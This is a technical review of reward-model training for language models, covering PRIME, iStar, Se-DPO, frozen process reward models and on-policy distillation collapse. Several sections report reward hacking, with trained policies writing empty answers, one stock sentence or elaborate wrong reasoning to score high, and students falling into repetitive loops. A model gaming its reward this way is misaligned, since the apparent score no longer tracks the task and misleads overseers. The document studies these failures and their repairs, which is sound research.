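PRIME beat outcome-only training at both sizes, which supports Cui and colleagues' claim that an updated token reward is useful. But the table reports only each run's best validation score, so it doesn't show any later decline. On WebShop, PRIME initially kept pace with iStar, then stopped improving and fluctuated sharply. Its reward model was updated throughout, so updating wasn't enough to keep this run stable.

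The paper attributes the instability to noise from rewarding individual tokens in long interactions. One ablation supports this. When iStar rewarded tokens instead of whole steps, its success rate fell from 89.1% to 82.0% on WebShop, close to PRIME's rate, and from 93.0% to 89.1% on VisualSokoban. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 89.1% on WebShop is 2.6 points above iStar's three-run average. The paper shows PRIME's validation scores but not its token rewards, so reward hacking remains a possible cause of the instability.

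Another ablation added the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages. This lowered success to 81.3% on WebShop and 88.3% on VisualSokoban. The paper concludes that credit for a step should depend on final success, to prevent exploitation. But iStar's formula doesn't impose that condition, because it only adds the step advantage to the episode advantage. If a failed episode has an advantage of −1, a step with a reward two standard deviations above average still gets a total of +1, and training reinforces it.

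The paper also reports that step rewards rose early in training, before episode rewards did, and interprets this as a sign that the agent learned good local actions first. A simpler explanation is that the policy and reward model became more alike, which is all a rise in the average reward shows when the current policy is in the denominator. The early rise was clearest on VisualSokoban, where the policy started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images, and the reward model started as the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward model apparently scored moves from the agent's written reasoning, without the image of the board, which makes it harder to say why its rewards helped.

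Episodes took fewer turns as success improved, so the agents didn't collect reward by prolonging tasks. The paper doesn't report how many tokens they wrote per turn.

SOTOPIA is a set of role-played social scenarios. No program can check success in them, so GPT-4o rates how well an agent achieves its goals. On the hard scenarios, iStar averaged 8.06 against the best baseline's 7.92 when the model talked to itself, and 7.16 against 6.68 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%. The same kind of rating also decides which episodes count as successes for the reward model. If the agent learned to get higher ratings without achieving more, retraining the reward model would reinforce the mistake, and the evaluation would not reveal it.

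The iStar experiments show that updated rewards can work well without a KL penalty. None of them freezes the reward model, so they don't show that the updates were necessary.

### Token rewards change even when no policy games them

Freezing a log-ratio reward also requires choosing when to freeze it. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured how token rewards change during ordinary DPO. Because DPO trains on fixed responses, no policy was generating new text to exploit those rewards, so reward hacking can't explain the changes.

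They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 preference pairs and measured token log-ratios on 200 other examples at 15 checkpoints. Of the tokens whose log-ratios, positive or negative, were in the largest fifth early in training, only 56% were still there late in training. Random selection would give an overlap of about 20%, so the early rewards contained some lasting information.

Part of this change is expected. The two models are identical at the start of DPO, so all log-ratios are zero, and the small differences that appear early in training produce an unreliable ranking. Zhao and colleagues found that the rankings grew closer to the final one as training continued. This is a good reason not to freeze a reward early in DPO, but it doesn't show that the reward of a fully trained DPO model, like the one in RTO, would have kept changing.

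Their method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight called its credit. A small network sets the credit from the size of the token's current log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Credit changes even more than the log-ratios do. In a separate training run, the top fifths of tokens by credit at the early and final checkpoints overlapped by only 33.6%.

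Another tested version calculates credit once, after about 4% of training, and then freezes it. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in that order. TGDPO is an earlier method that takes its token weights from a separately trained teacher. The models PairRM and ArmoRM labelled the preference pairs.

| Model and labels | DPO | Frozen credit | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
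| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 | 42.3 / 31.2 | 43.9 / 34.3 | 47.2 / 42.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 42.5 / 40.5 | 50.6 / 43.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 | 30.1 / 23.8 | 35.8 / 25.4 | 34.2 / 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 | 41.2 / 27.3 | 43.0 / 30.7 | 44.4 / 29.6 |

Credit frozen 4% of the way through training was only slightly better than none, while credit that kept changing helped much more. The comparison with TGDPO is more informative because its weights come from a model that has finished training. On the two smaller models, TGDPO and Se-DPO each won two of the four comparisons, so Se-DPO clearly beat a fixed, fully trained source only on the 8-billion-parameter model. However, Se-DPO's results on the smaller models may have been limited by LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

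Continual updating also had drawbacks. On Llama-3-8B with ArmoRM labels, the average AlpacaEval answer was 21% longer with Se-DPO than with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate was still higher, at 47.4% compared with 38.2%, but the score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that rates answers out of ten, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With PairRM labels, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4, and Se-DPO scored 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics. Se-DPO's updates follow the model's own changing log-ratios on a fixed dataset, whereas PRIME's use verdicts on new rollouts, which can contradict what the reward model has learned.

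### How policies exploit frozen explicit reward models

Two studies trained policies on frozen explicit PRMs, so any failure they found can't depend on the log-ratio form.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two process reward models (PRMs) from the same language model and collection of mathematics solutions. The supervised PRM learned from human labels for each step, while the unsupervised one learned from the language model's own probabilities that a given step contained the first error. Each PRM then provided the reward for training three Qwen2.5 policies. The runs used PURE, which scores a solution by approximately its lowest step reward, and lasted up to 532 updates with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

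Every policy trained on the supervised PRM collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B began to write empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates, and the PRM gave these empty answers a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed before update 50, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred updates. Adding an outcome verifier for 10% of the training data didn't prevent the collapse, and in one run the smallest policy collapsed earlier with the verifier than without it.

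The KL penalty was far too weak to matter here. Even if the reference model wrote an empty answer only once in a billion attempts, a policy that always wrote one would receive a penalty of just 0.001 × log(10⁹), or about 0.02, compared with a reward of 0.65.

The unsupervised PRM failed less often. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit it after about 100 updates by writing one sensible opening step, such as splitting an equation into two cases, and then stopping. Those fragments earned rewards between 0.94 and 0.99. The two Qwen2.5-Math policies finished training on this PRM with no sign of reward hacking, even without a verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on verdicts alone. A policy can therefore train on a frozen reward model for a run of this length without exploiting it, although a longer run might have failed.

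Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM with the supervised method, using step labels from the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this one too, by writing a full solution as a single long step, with a correct answer in the example they print. The training method was the same as for the supervised PRM, so the different labels must explain why the policy no longer wrote empty answers.

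PURE's scoring rule helps explain why the policies wrote so few steps. Adding a step can reduce the lowest score in a solution but never raise it, so a policy does well by writing one safe step and stopping, or by putting everything into a single step. A summed log-ratio does not generally reward using fewer steps, although it can still favour short answers early in a run.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found the same exploit with a different PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only PRM scores as rewards. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which also scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, the policy learned to write the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero.

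Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which scores a solution by its final step, led the policy to a different exploit, writing elaborate but wrong reasoning. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original model's solutions, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores of the larger 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so the policy seems to have learned phrases that this kind of PRM particularly favours. Given the low accuracy, the remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

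This was a severe test because the policy was so weak. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one correct answer. When a policy solves so few problems, training has few correct solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the PRM is the easiest way left to raise the reward. The stronger policies in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments could gain reward by solving problems, and some did.

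### Comparing the runs

The table covers the reinforcement learning runs, including Cui and colleagues' runs with PRIME.

| Run | Reward model | KL penalty | Outcome verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, default PRIME | updated | none | yes | kept improving over 800 steps |
| Cui and colleagues, updated EurusPRM | updated | none | yes | better than frozen EurusPRM |
| Cui and colleagues, frozen EurusPRM | frozen | none | yes | reward model's accuracy declined |
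| Zhong and colleagues, chat | frozen, plus a frozen explicit model | 0.01 | no | beat PPO by 7.5 points on adjusted AlpacaEval 2 |
| Zhong and colleagues, summaries | frozen | 0.05 | no | preferred to DPO in 61% of comparisons |
| PRIME on WebShop | updated | none | yes | 81.5% success at best, then unstable |
| iStar on WebShop | updated | none | yes | 86.5% success at best |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, supervised PRM | frozen, explicit | 0.001 | none, or on 10% of data | empty answers from all three policies |
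| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B | frozen, explicit | 0.001 | none, or on 10% of data | a single opening step |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math | frozen, explicit | 0.001 | none, or on 10% of data | no sign of reward hacking |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork PRM | frozen, explicit | not stated | no | elaborate wrong reasoning, at most 4% accuracy |
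| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen PRM | frozen, explicit | not stated | no | one stock sentence, 0% accuracy |

The two EurusPRM runs are the only pair that differ solely in whether the reward model is updated. For a given policy, Gadetsky and colleagues change either the PRM or the presence of a verifier, so their results show that the choice of frozen PRM can determine whether a run collapses. PRIME and iStar both update their reward models, but they differ in the loss used to train the reward model, whether tokens or steps receive rewards, and how later rewards count. RTO freezes the reward, but it also differs from PRIME in its task, penalty and verifier, so its success can't show whether PRIME needs updates. None of these comparisons changes only the KL penalty.

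## Length and repetition under a frozen teacher

In on-policy distillation, the numerator of the log-ratio normally comes from a frozen teacher that scores the student's rollouts throughout training, usually with no verifier to correct it. Some of these runs fail, and when they do, the student usually keeps writing until it hits the length limit. Others work well with the same loss, and researchers have repaired several of the failing runs without retraining the teacher. These results suggest that a frozen reward model does not always fail eventually.

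The failures have no obvious cause in the formulas. The denominator is the current policy, the log-ratio has a weight of one, and each token is credited only with its own reward. Under these conditions, the optimal policy matches the teacher at every position, and extra length adds no reward.

### A run that worked and a run that collapsed

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* compared two teacher–student pairs. In the first, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. At the start of the run, the log-ratio therefore compared a trained model with its own starting point, as a DPO reward does. In the second pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model not yet fine-tuned to answer questions.

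Both runs lasted 100 rounds of 256 responses, with a KL penalty of 0.001 for diverging from the initial student. Responses could have up to 16,384 tokens in the first run and 8,192 in the second. The table shows the results on the 90 problems of AIME 2024 to 2026. Truncated responses reached the token limit before they ended.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean length | Truncated | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
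| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first student closed most of the gap to its teacher and wrote slightly shorter answers. The second became a little more accurate, but almost none of its responses ended on their own. It can't have been copying its teacher, which wrote about 3,000 tokens on average and almost always stopped. At least 61% of the second student's responses reached the length limit without severe repetition, so failure to stop was more widespread than severe repetition, which can explain only part of it.

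In both runs the loss and the average advantage settled smoothly, with no sign of a problem. Cui and colleagues therefore conclude that the optimization succeeded but had the wrong goal. As support, they report that in both pairs the trained students' responses were still likely under the initial students, which suggests that training selected from existing behavior rather than creating new behavior.

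This check is less informative for repetitive text because almost any language model can predict the next repetition after a few. A long loop therefore has a high average token probability even under a model that would rarely have started it. The fact that 4.2% of responses were severely repetitive before training is better evidence that the behavior already existed.

The successful runs fit the same explanation. Cui and colleagues drew 256 responses per problem from the JustRL student before and after training, and did the same for a third pair, whose teacher was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Training raised the success rate on most problems the initial student could already solve (90.6% of them in the JustRL pair). But after further sampling and manual review, no problem remained that only a trained student had solved. The paper acknowledges that this procedure favoured that result, because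 only the initial student got extra attempts at the problems it had missed.

### How the teacher scored the first responses

The most useful diagnostic requires no training. For each initial student, Cui and colleagues calculated the teacher's average advantage per token on each response, then divided the responses into ten equal groups by that average. For the JustRL pair, responses in the groups with higher advantages were shorter and more often correct. For the Qwen3 pair, accuracy was close to zero in every group, while length, truncation and repetition increased with the advantage. They found a similar failure with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as teachers.

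One response in the top group consisted of the fragment "T 10" repeated more than 2,000 times. Another repeated the string ".slfwith" 2,155 times and then ended on its own. The teacher would hardly ever generate such text, yet both responses scored better than ordinary attempts at the problems.

Cui and colleagues describe these as the responses the teacher prefers, but a response can rank high even when the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does. The log-ratio is negative on average on the student's own text, so the top group may contain only the responses with the smallest penalties. Suppose an ordinary response has 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.3, for a total of −300. A looping response might begin with 40 tokens of nonsense at −2 each and continue with 8,000 repeated tokens at −0.001 each, for a total of −88 and an average of −0.011. The looping response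 ranks higher by both total and average, even though all its tokens have negative log-ratios.

They also report that the collapsed student learned this ranking. Training lowered the likelihood of the worst 10% of initial responses, ranked by advantage, far more than that of the best 10%. The two changes in negative log-likelihood differed by about 26, compared with 0.07 in the successful run. But a student that mostly writes endless text will assign ordinary answers a low probability, whatever made it write that way, so this gap may be a consequence of the collapse.

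The PRIME paper's argument from distribution shift fits this case poorly, because the scores were already misleading before the first update. Retraining on verdicts might still have corrected them, but a student that solves 0.2% of problems produces very few right answers to learn from. If the training problems were about as hard, PRIME's filter would have discarded nearly all of them as too hard.

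### Padding and early stopping

Ranking whole responses doesn't show how training on single tokens would produce long responses. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that students exploit the average log-ratio. In their account, the student learns to pad a bad answer with filler tokens, which bring the average closer to zero, until the penalty has almost vanished. It can also write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and stop before the log-ratios turn negative.

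When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a Qwen3-4B teacher that had undergone further reinforcement learning, its responses grew to the length limit. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with a similarly prepared Qwen3-1.7B teacher, its responses shrank late in training to a few safe words. In both runs, the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

The loss printed in the paper uses each token's own log-ratio as its advantage, so it doesn't reward the student for raising the average by padding. If a wrong answer has 100 tokens at −0.5 each and the student adds 900 filler tokens at zero, the average rises to −0.05. Each bad token still receives −0.5 and each filler token receives zero, so no update makes the filler more likely.

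A weaker form of the padding account still holds if the loss is averaged within each response before responses are combined, as in Cui and colleagues' runs. In the example, padding then cuts the weight on each bad token to a tenth. The filler is still not reinforced directly, but an early token that tends to lead to long responses receives a weaker penalty than an equally bad one that leads to short responses. Over many updates, this could favour longer responses.

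Responses can grow to the length limit without such dilution. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) averaged over all the tokens in a batch, so padding one response barely changed the weight of its tokens, yet their students' responses still reached the limit.

Another problem with the early-stopping account is that the end token also has a log-ratio. Suppose an opening of 20 tokens earns +0.1 per token, and the student then stops with probability 0.9 where the teacher would stop with probability one in a million. The end token earns −13.7, so the average for the whole response is −0.56. Stopping there would be advantageous only if the teacher also gave the end token a fairly high probability, or if the training code left that token out. Wang and colleagues don't report what the end tokens earned, so the cause of their short responses remains unclear.

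The rising average advantage also doesn't show whether the reward led the student to produce predictable filler. It shows only that the student and teacher agree more, which they would do on such text regardless of why the student produced it.

Wang and colleagues' other explanation, that some teachers rank a given student's responses badly, is closer to what Cui and colleagues found. Cui and colleagues subtracted the average log-ratio of wrong responses from the average for right ones. With the strongest of four teachers, the difference stayed negative and Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned little. With a weaker teacher, the difference began negative and later became positive, and the student then improved the most. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper describes the strongest teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but its final results give 13.5% for the same teacher, student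 and type of training. The student with the weaker teacher scored 13.7%.

### Two different end tokens

Yang and colleagues found a more mundane cause, a mismatch between the tokens that the student and teacher use to stop. Many models have several tokens that can end a response. Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually stops with an end-of-text token, while Qwen3-4B, which is trained to chat, usually stops with an end-of-turn token. Distillation scores the exact token the student sampled, so a student that stops in the right place but with the other token receives a penalty for stopping.

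Suppose the student stops with probability 0.8, always using the end-of-text token. The teacher stops with probability 0.951, but gives the end-of-text token only 0.001 and the end-of-turn token 0.95. The student's token gets a reward of log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7. If both tokens counted as the same action, the reward for stopping would be log(0.951/0.8), or +0.17.

The student can't easily switch to the teacher's end token, because it receives credit only for tokens it samples. Yang and colleagues measured the token's probability in the student at about 10⁻¹¹ near the end of responses. Their run sampled 12,800 responses, so the token would almost certainly never appear. Meanwhile, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and responses grew until they reached the length limit. Many contained the correct answer early, followed by thousands of redundant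 tokens.

Comparing several corrections allowed them to isolate the cause:

- Letting either token end a response during generation, with the log-ratio unchanged, barely altered the growth in length.
- Moving the teacher's probability for every end token onto the one the student uses prevented most of the growth.
- Adding up the end tokens' probabilities in both models, so that stopping counts as one action, worked about as well.
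- So did moving the teacher's probability and also barring the student from the other end tokens.

The first correction changed only how the student generated text, while the others changed the log-ratio for stopping. So in this pair, the log-ratio on a single kind of token caused most of the growth in length. Counting the end tokens as one action also shortened responses in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although the Llama student's responses were still much longer than its teacher's. The Gemma result is more surprising because its student and teacher officially recognize the same two end tokens, though they prefer different ones.

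Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base are also the pair that collapsed in Cui and colleagues' experiment. The two groups used different prompts, and Cui and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, but mismatched end tokens could explain why so many of their responses were truncated without being severely repetitive. The mismatch can't explain every case. Wang and colleagues saw length explode in a student already trained for chat, which should have used the same end token as its teacher, and saw responses shrink in a base student, where a mismatch should have made them longer.

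Yang and colleagues also found growth in response length that their correction didn't prevent. They used the final version of K2-Horizon-7B as the teacher and its earlier versions as students. The version taken after pretraining already gave the teacher's end token some probability, and ordinary distillation taught it to use that token. But later in the run it stopped ending its responses with either end token, and length rose to the limit. Counting the tokens as one action slowed this second rise but didn't stop it. Students from later stages of development remained stable, but their runs lasted 200 updates, compared with 400 for the runs that failed.

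They do offer a partial explanation for a milder, temporary growth early in the corrected runs. The usual rule credits each token only with its own log-ratio, so it ignores the divergence that will accumulate if the student continues. Let p be the student's probability of stopping, and let C be the expected divergence over the rest of the response, counted as zero if the student stops now. They prove that following the exact gradient of the whole-response divergence would add p × C to the expected update of the end token's raw score. This amount is never negative, so the usual rule always pushes less strongly towards stopping than the exact gradient would.

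The usual rule and the exact gradient can differ greatly. Suppose the student stops with probability 0.1 and the teacher with probability 0.06, and that continuing adds an expected divergence of 20. If all the ways of continuing count as one token, the usual rule changes the stopping score by −0.05. The exact gradient changes it by +1.75 because it includes the later divergence that stopping would avoid. The push toward stopping that the usual rule omits shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, which would fit responses that first grow longer and later shorten.

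### Loops that the teacher continues

A student that fails to stop has to keep generating text, and repetition is easy to sustain. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to the same mathematics prompts before and after distillation. The share containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

They then tested the teacher on the student's loops by building prefixes with different numbers of copies of the repeating unit and comparing the two models' predictions for the same following tokens. With sixteen copies, the divergence between student and teacher fell by a factor of 63, and the teacher also became more certain of the next token. When the teacher continued from the student's loops, always choosing its most probable token, it kept repeating the loop in 93% of cases.

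This resolves the apparent contradiction in Cui and colleagues' results. A teacher that never starts a loop can still predict the next repetition almost perfectly once a loop has begun. The log-ratios inside the loop are close to zero, so a looping response ranks above a genuine attempt that has many small disagreements with the teacher.

Yu and colleagues call this a hack in which the student steers the teacher into agreement, but the update they use doesn't reward steering. A token that begins a loop gets credit only for its own log-ratio, which may well be negative, and not for the low-penalty tokens that follow. A more cautious reading is that the training signal disappears in loops. The expected update depends on the divergence between the models, so when they agree, nothing pushes the student out of the loop. Other changes, such as a falling probability of stopping, can then increase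 the number of responses that enter loops and stay there.

Crediting tokens with later rewards wouldn't necessarily help, because adding up those rewards can itself encourage repetition. Also, the expected future divergence inside a loop is close to zero, so the missing push towards stopping described in Yang and colleagues' proof is close to zero too.

Another experiment confirms that the student learns very little from tokens on which it and the teacher agree. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. Training only on the 60% of positions where the models matched best gave an average accuracy of 7.2% on nine benchmarks, close to the 6.9% from training on all positions. Training only on the 20% with the worst mismatch gave 14.6%, but mean response length in that run rose from about 22,400 to 29,700 tokens. A student can therefore become much more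 accurate while its trouble with stopping gets worse.

### Repairs that left the teacher frozen

Every repair in the table below left the teacher's weights unchanged, which suggests that a frozen teacher alone is not enough to cause collapse. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base in every run except the warm-up run, which started from a fine-tuned version of it. The benchmarks differ between papers, so accuracies are comparable only within one paper.

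| Repair | Teacher | Accuracy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking truncated responses (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Masking truncated responses (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Masking truncated responses (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Supervised warm-up (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Clipping large log-ratios (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B after RL | 28.1% | 28.6% |
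| Clipping large log-ratios (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B after RL | 26.7% | 28.1% |
| Compressing log-ratios (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B after RL | 28.1% | 30.4% |
| Compressing log-ratios (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B after RL | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| TIDE (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 20.3% |

With masking, a response that reaches the length limit contributes nothing to the update. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the masked run at first behaved like the original. As more responses reached the limit, the mask removed more of them, and the student recovered. Accuracy improved by 3.08 points even though only about 10% of the sampled responses still contributed to the update. The gains with the other two teachers were 0.51 and 2.58 points, and with Qwen3-8B accuracy fell slightly on two of the four benchmarks.

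This recovery is hard to explain by mismatched end tokens alone. Masking discards the responses with no end token and keeps those that have one, so any penalty for ending remains. Cui and colleagues also mention normalizing the advantages, which could turn a small penalty into a reward if it subtracts a negative average. Either way, the updates on responses with no end token must have contributed to the collapse, since removing those updates was enough to reverse it.

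The warm-up run started from a student that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and it never collapsed. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the student's cleaner responses, which left fewer loops for training to amplify. But fine-tuning may also have taught the student the teacher's end token, which could also explain the result. The fine-tuned student was also better at mathematics from the start, so the gain of 6.22 points is a poor measure of how much preventing the collapse helped.

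Aligning the end tokens is the most precise of these tests because it changes the log-ratio for only one action. It had a large effect on length but, outside Qwen3, only modest and inconsistent effects on accuracy. The Llama student's accuracy stayed near zero with or without it. Yang and colleagues also found that a Qwen3 student could keep much of its accuracy gain despite severe length growth, depending on the prompt format and the grader. One standard grader reads only the last 300 characters and misses some answer formats. It scored the Qwen3-4B teacher at 6.28%, which rose to 24.34% after they made it recognize equivalent formats. Some of the apparent accuracy loss in long responses may therefore come from correct answers that a grader missed.

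Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE, changes the signal in two ways. It replaces a negative log-ratio a with 2(exp(a/2) − 1), which cannot fall below −2. It also trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, whether or not the student sampled them. Each change applies only to the fifth of positions where the mismatch it targets is worst. Mean response length fell from 22,395 tokens to 7,294, and the share of responses without a final answer in the required format fell from 65.5% to 5.4%.

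Both changes would also help with mismatched end tokens. The penalty of −6.7 in the earlier example would shrink to −1.9, and the student could learn the teacher's end token without sampling it first. Yu and colleagues don't test this, but their results are consistent with it. When they cut the weight of the second part to a quarter, accuracy hardly changed, at 20.1%, while mean length rose to 26,900 tokens.

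The teacher in *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) wrote at great length. It was SU-01, a model for olympiad mathematics that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, while most of the students could write only 32,000 during training. Some of the growth in length was therefore faithful imitation, but truncation and repetition also increased. One student reached the right answer to an AIME problem and then repeated the same check 972 times.

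He and colleagues first removed the distillation loss from the tokens that end the reasoning and the response. For the student Intern-S2-Preview, this reduced truncation for a while, but it rose sharply again late in training, so penalties on the end tokens weren't the only cause. A KL penalty of 0.5 for diverging from the initial student reduced truncation to almost zero.

The earlier formula for the optimum shows why that penalty is so effective. When the initial student is the reference model, a penalty of weight c makes k equal to 1/(1+c). At c = 0.5, the optimum is therefore proportional to the teacher's probability to the power 2/3 times the initial student's to the power 1/3. Suppose that at some position the teacher would stop with probability 0.001 and the initial student with probability 0.8. If all the ways of continuing count as one outcome, the optimum stops with probability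 0.016, which is 16 times the teacher's probability. Over many positions, this makes responses end much sooner. With the weight of 0.001 that Cui and colleagues used, the optimum stops with almost exactly the teacher's probability.

On ProofBench, a test of mathematical proofs, Intern-S2-Preview scored 21.7 before training. After distillation, it scored 38.1 with the loss on end tokens removed, 38.5 with the KL penalty added, and 44.5 with both changes, close to the teacher's 45.0. A stronger penalty isn't always better. Another student, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 37.2 with a penalty weight of 0.5, 39.7 with 1.0, and 38.0 with 1.2.

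These repairs show that a frozen teacher isn't enough on its own to cause collapse, and that several collapsing runs could be fixed without updating the teacher. They don't show whether updating would also have helped, because none of these groups retrained a teacher on verdicts for comparison. Most of the runs were also short. K2-Horizon failed late, after the student had already learned its teacher's end token, which is the kind of breakdown the PRIME paper would predict. The cause is still unknown, and a run with an updated teacher would help test that prediction.

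### When the distillation signal is too weak

A log-ratio can also keep responses short, in which case weakening it should let them grow. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*. They trained students on verdicts and on a frozen self-teacher that could see the solution. Their distillation loss compares the two models' full distributions and caps each token's contribution, so it is related to the log-ratio reward but not identical to it.

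For Llama-3.2-1B on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the gradient from the verifier's verdicts was on average about 12,700 times as large as the gradient from the teacher. Jiang and colleagues report that responses grew steadily longer as the student repeatedly checked answers that were already correct. The verifier scores only the final number, so it does not penalize the extra checks. The teacher gives them a low probability, but its gradient was too small to discourage them. After the researchers rescaled both signals and adjusted the teacher's weight token by token, the average training reward reached 0.822.

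This is weak evidence about length. The response shown in the paper is a made-up illustration, and the paper reports no length measurements for the run. The low reward of 0.072 cited for comparison comes from a run trained on verdicts alone, which had no teacher signal to drown out. The verdict loss is also averaged within each response, which dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers and could have lengthened responses even without a weak teacher.

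Cui and colleagues' successful teacher-student pair is a clearer example of a log-ratio reward shortening text. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, wrote solutions with a mean length of 9,300 tokens. Over 100 rounds of training, the student's mean length fell from 11,190 tokens to 9,720.

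## Rare tokens and stronger reward weights

Ordinary distillation weights the log-ratio and the KL penalty equally, so the student's target is the teacher. A larger weight on the log-ratio moves the target past the teacher, and the formula for the optimum then predicts extra probability for tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. Several groups raised the weight in 2026, usually hoping to train students that outperform their teachers.

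### Generalized on-policy distillation

*Learning beyond Teacher*, published in February 2026, calls its method generalized on-policy distillation. The method maximizes

λ E[ log( π_T / π_ref ) ] − KL( π_S ‖ π_ref )

where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student, and λ is the weight called k in the earlier formulas. Each token gets credit only for its own reward, so its advantage is

A_t = log π_T − log π_S + (λ − 1)( log π_T − log π_ref )

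The first difference is ordinary distillation, and it vanishes as the student approaches the teacher. The second doesn't depend on the student, so it continues to change the student's probabilities even after they match the teacher's. The updates balance only when the student's probabilities at each position match the optimum derived earlier, with k = λ.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode was both the starting student and the reference model. Two copies of the same model, trained with reinforcement learning on verdicts, served as teachers, one for mathematics and one for code. The experimenters tried reward weights from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, with 50 updates per run.

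Below λ = 1, the student's accuracy and response length were between those of the starting student and the teacher, and both rose with λ. At λ = 1 the student roughly matched the teacher. At 1.25 it beat the teacher in both subjects, but at 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Responses kept getting longer as λ rose above 1. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three coding benchmarks. The last two columns come from a second set of teachers, trained with 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 for mathematics and 300 for code.

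| Model | Mathematics | Code | Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | Code, longer-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

### How a student passes its teacher

Suppose the teacher is the exact optimum for some reward R with a KL price of β, so that π_T is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β). Raising the log-ratio's weight to λ then gives

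π_ref · ( π_T / π_ref )^λ ∝ π_ref · exp( λR/β )

This is the optimum for the same reward with a smaller KL coefficient, β/λ. With λ = 1.25, the student is trained toward the policy that the teacher's own training would have produced with a 20% smaller penalty. If the reference model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and the teacher 50%, the teacher's training has multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4. A weight of 1.25 multiplies them by 4^1.25, or about 5.7, which gives 59%. A weight of 1.5 gives 67%, and the student can reach these rates without having any of its answers graded.

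The exponent applies equally to every other difference between the two models, which is why it also raises token C in the three-token example. If reinforcement learning happened to make a useless phrase more common in the teacher, a student with λ above 1 will use that phrase even more often than the teacher does. The same operation therefore produces both the gain and the overshoot, and the result depends on how much of the log-ratio reflects real improvement.

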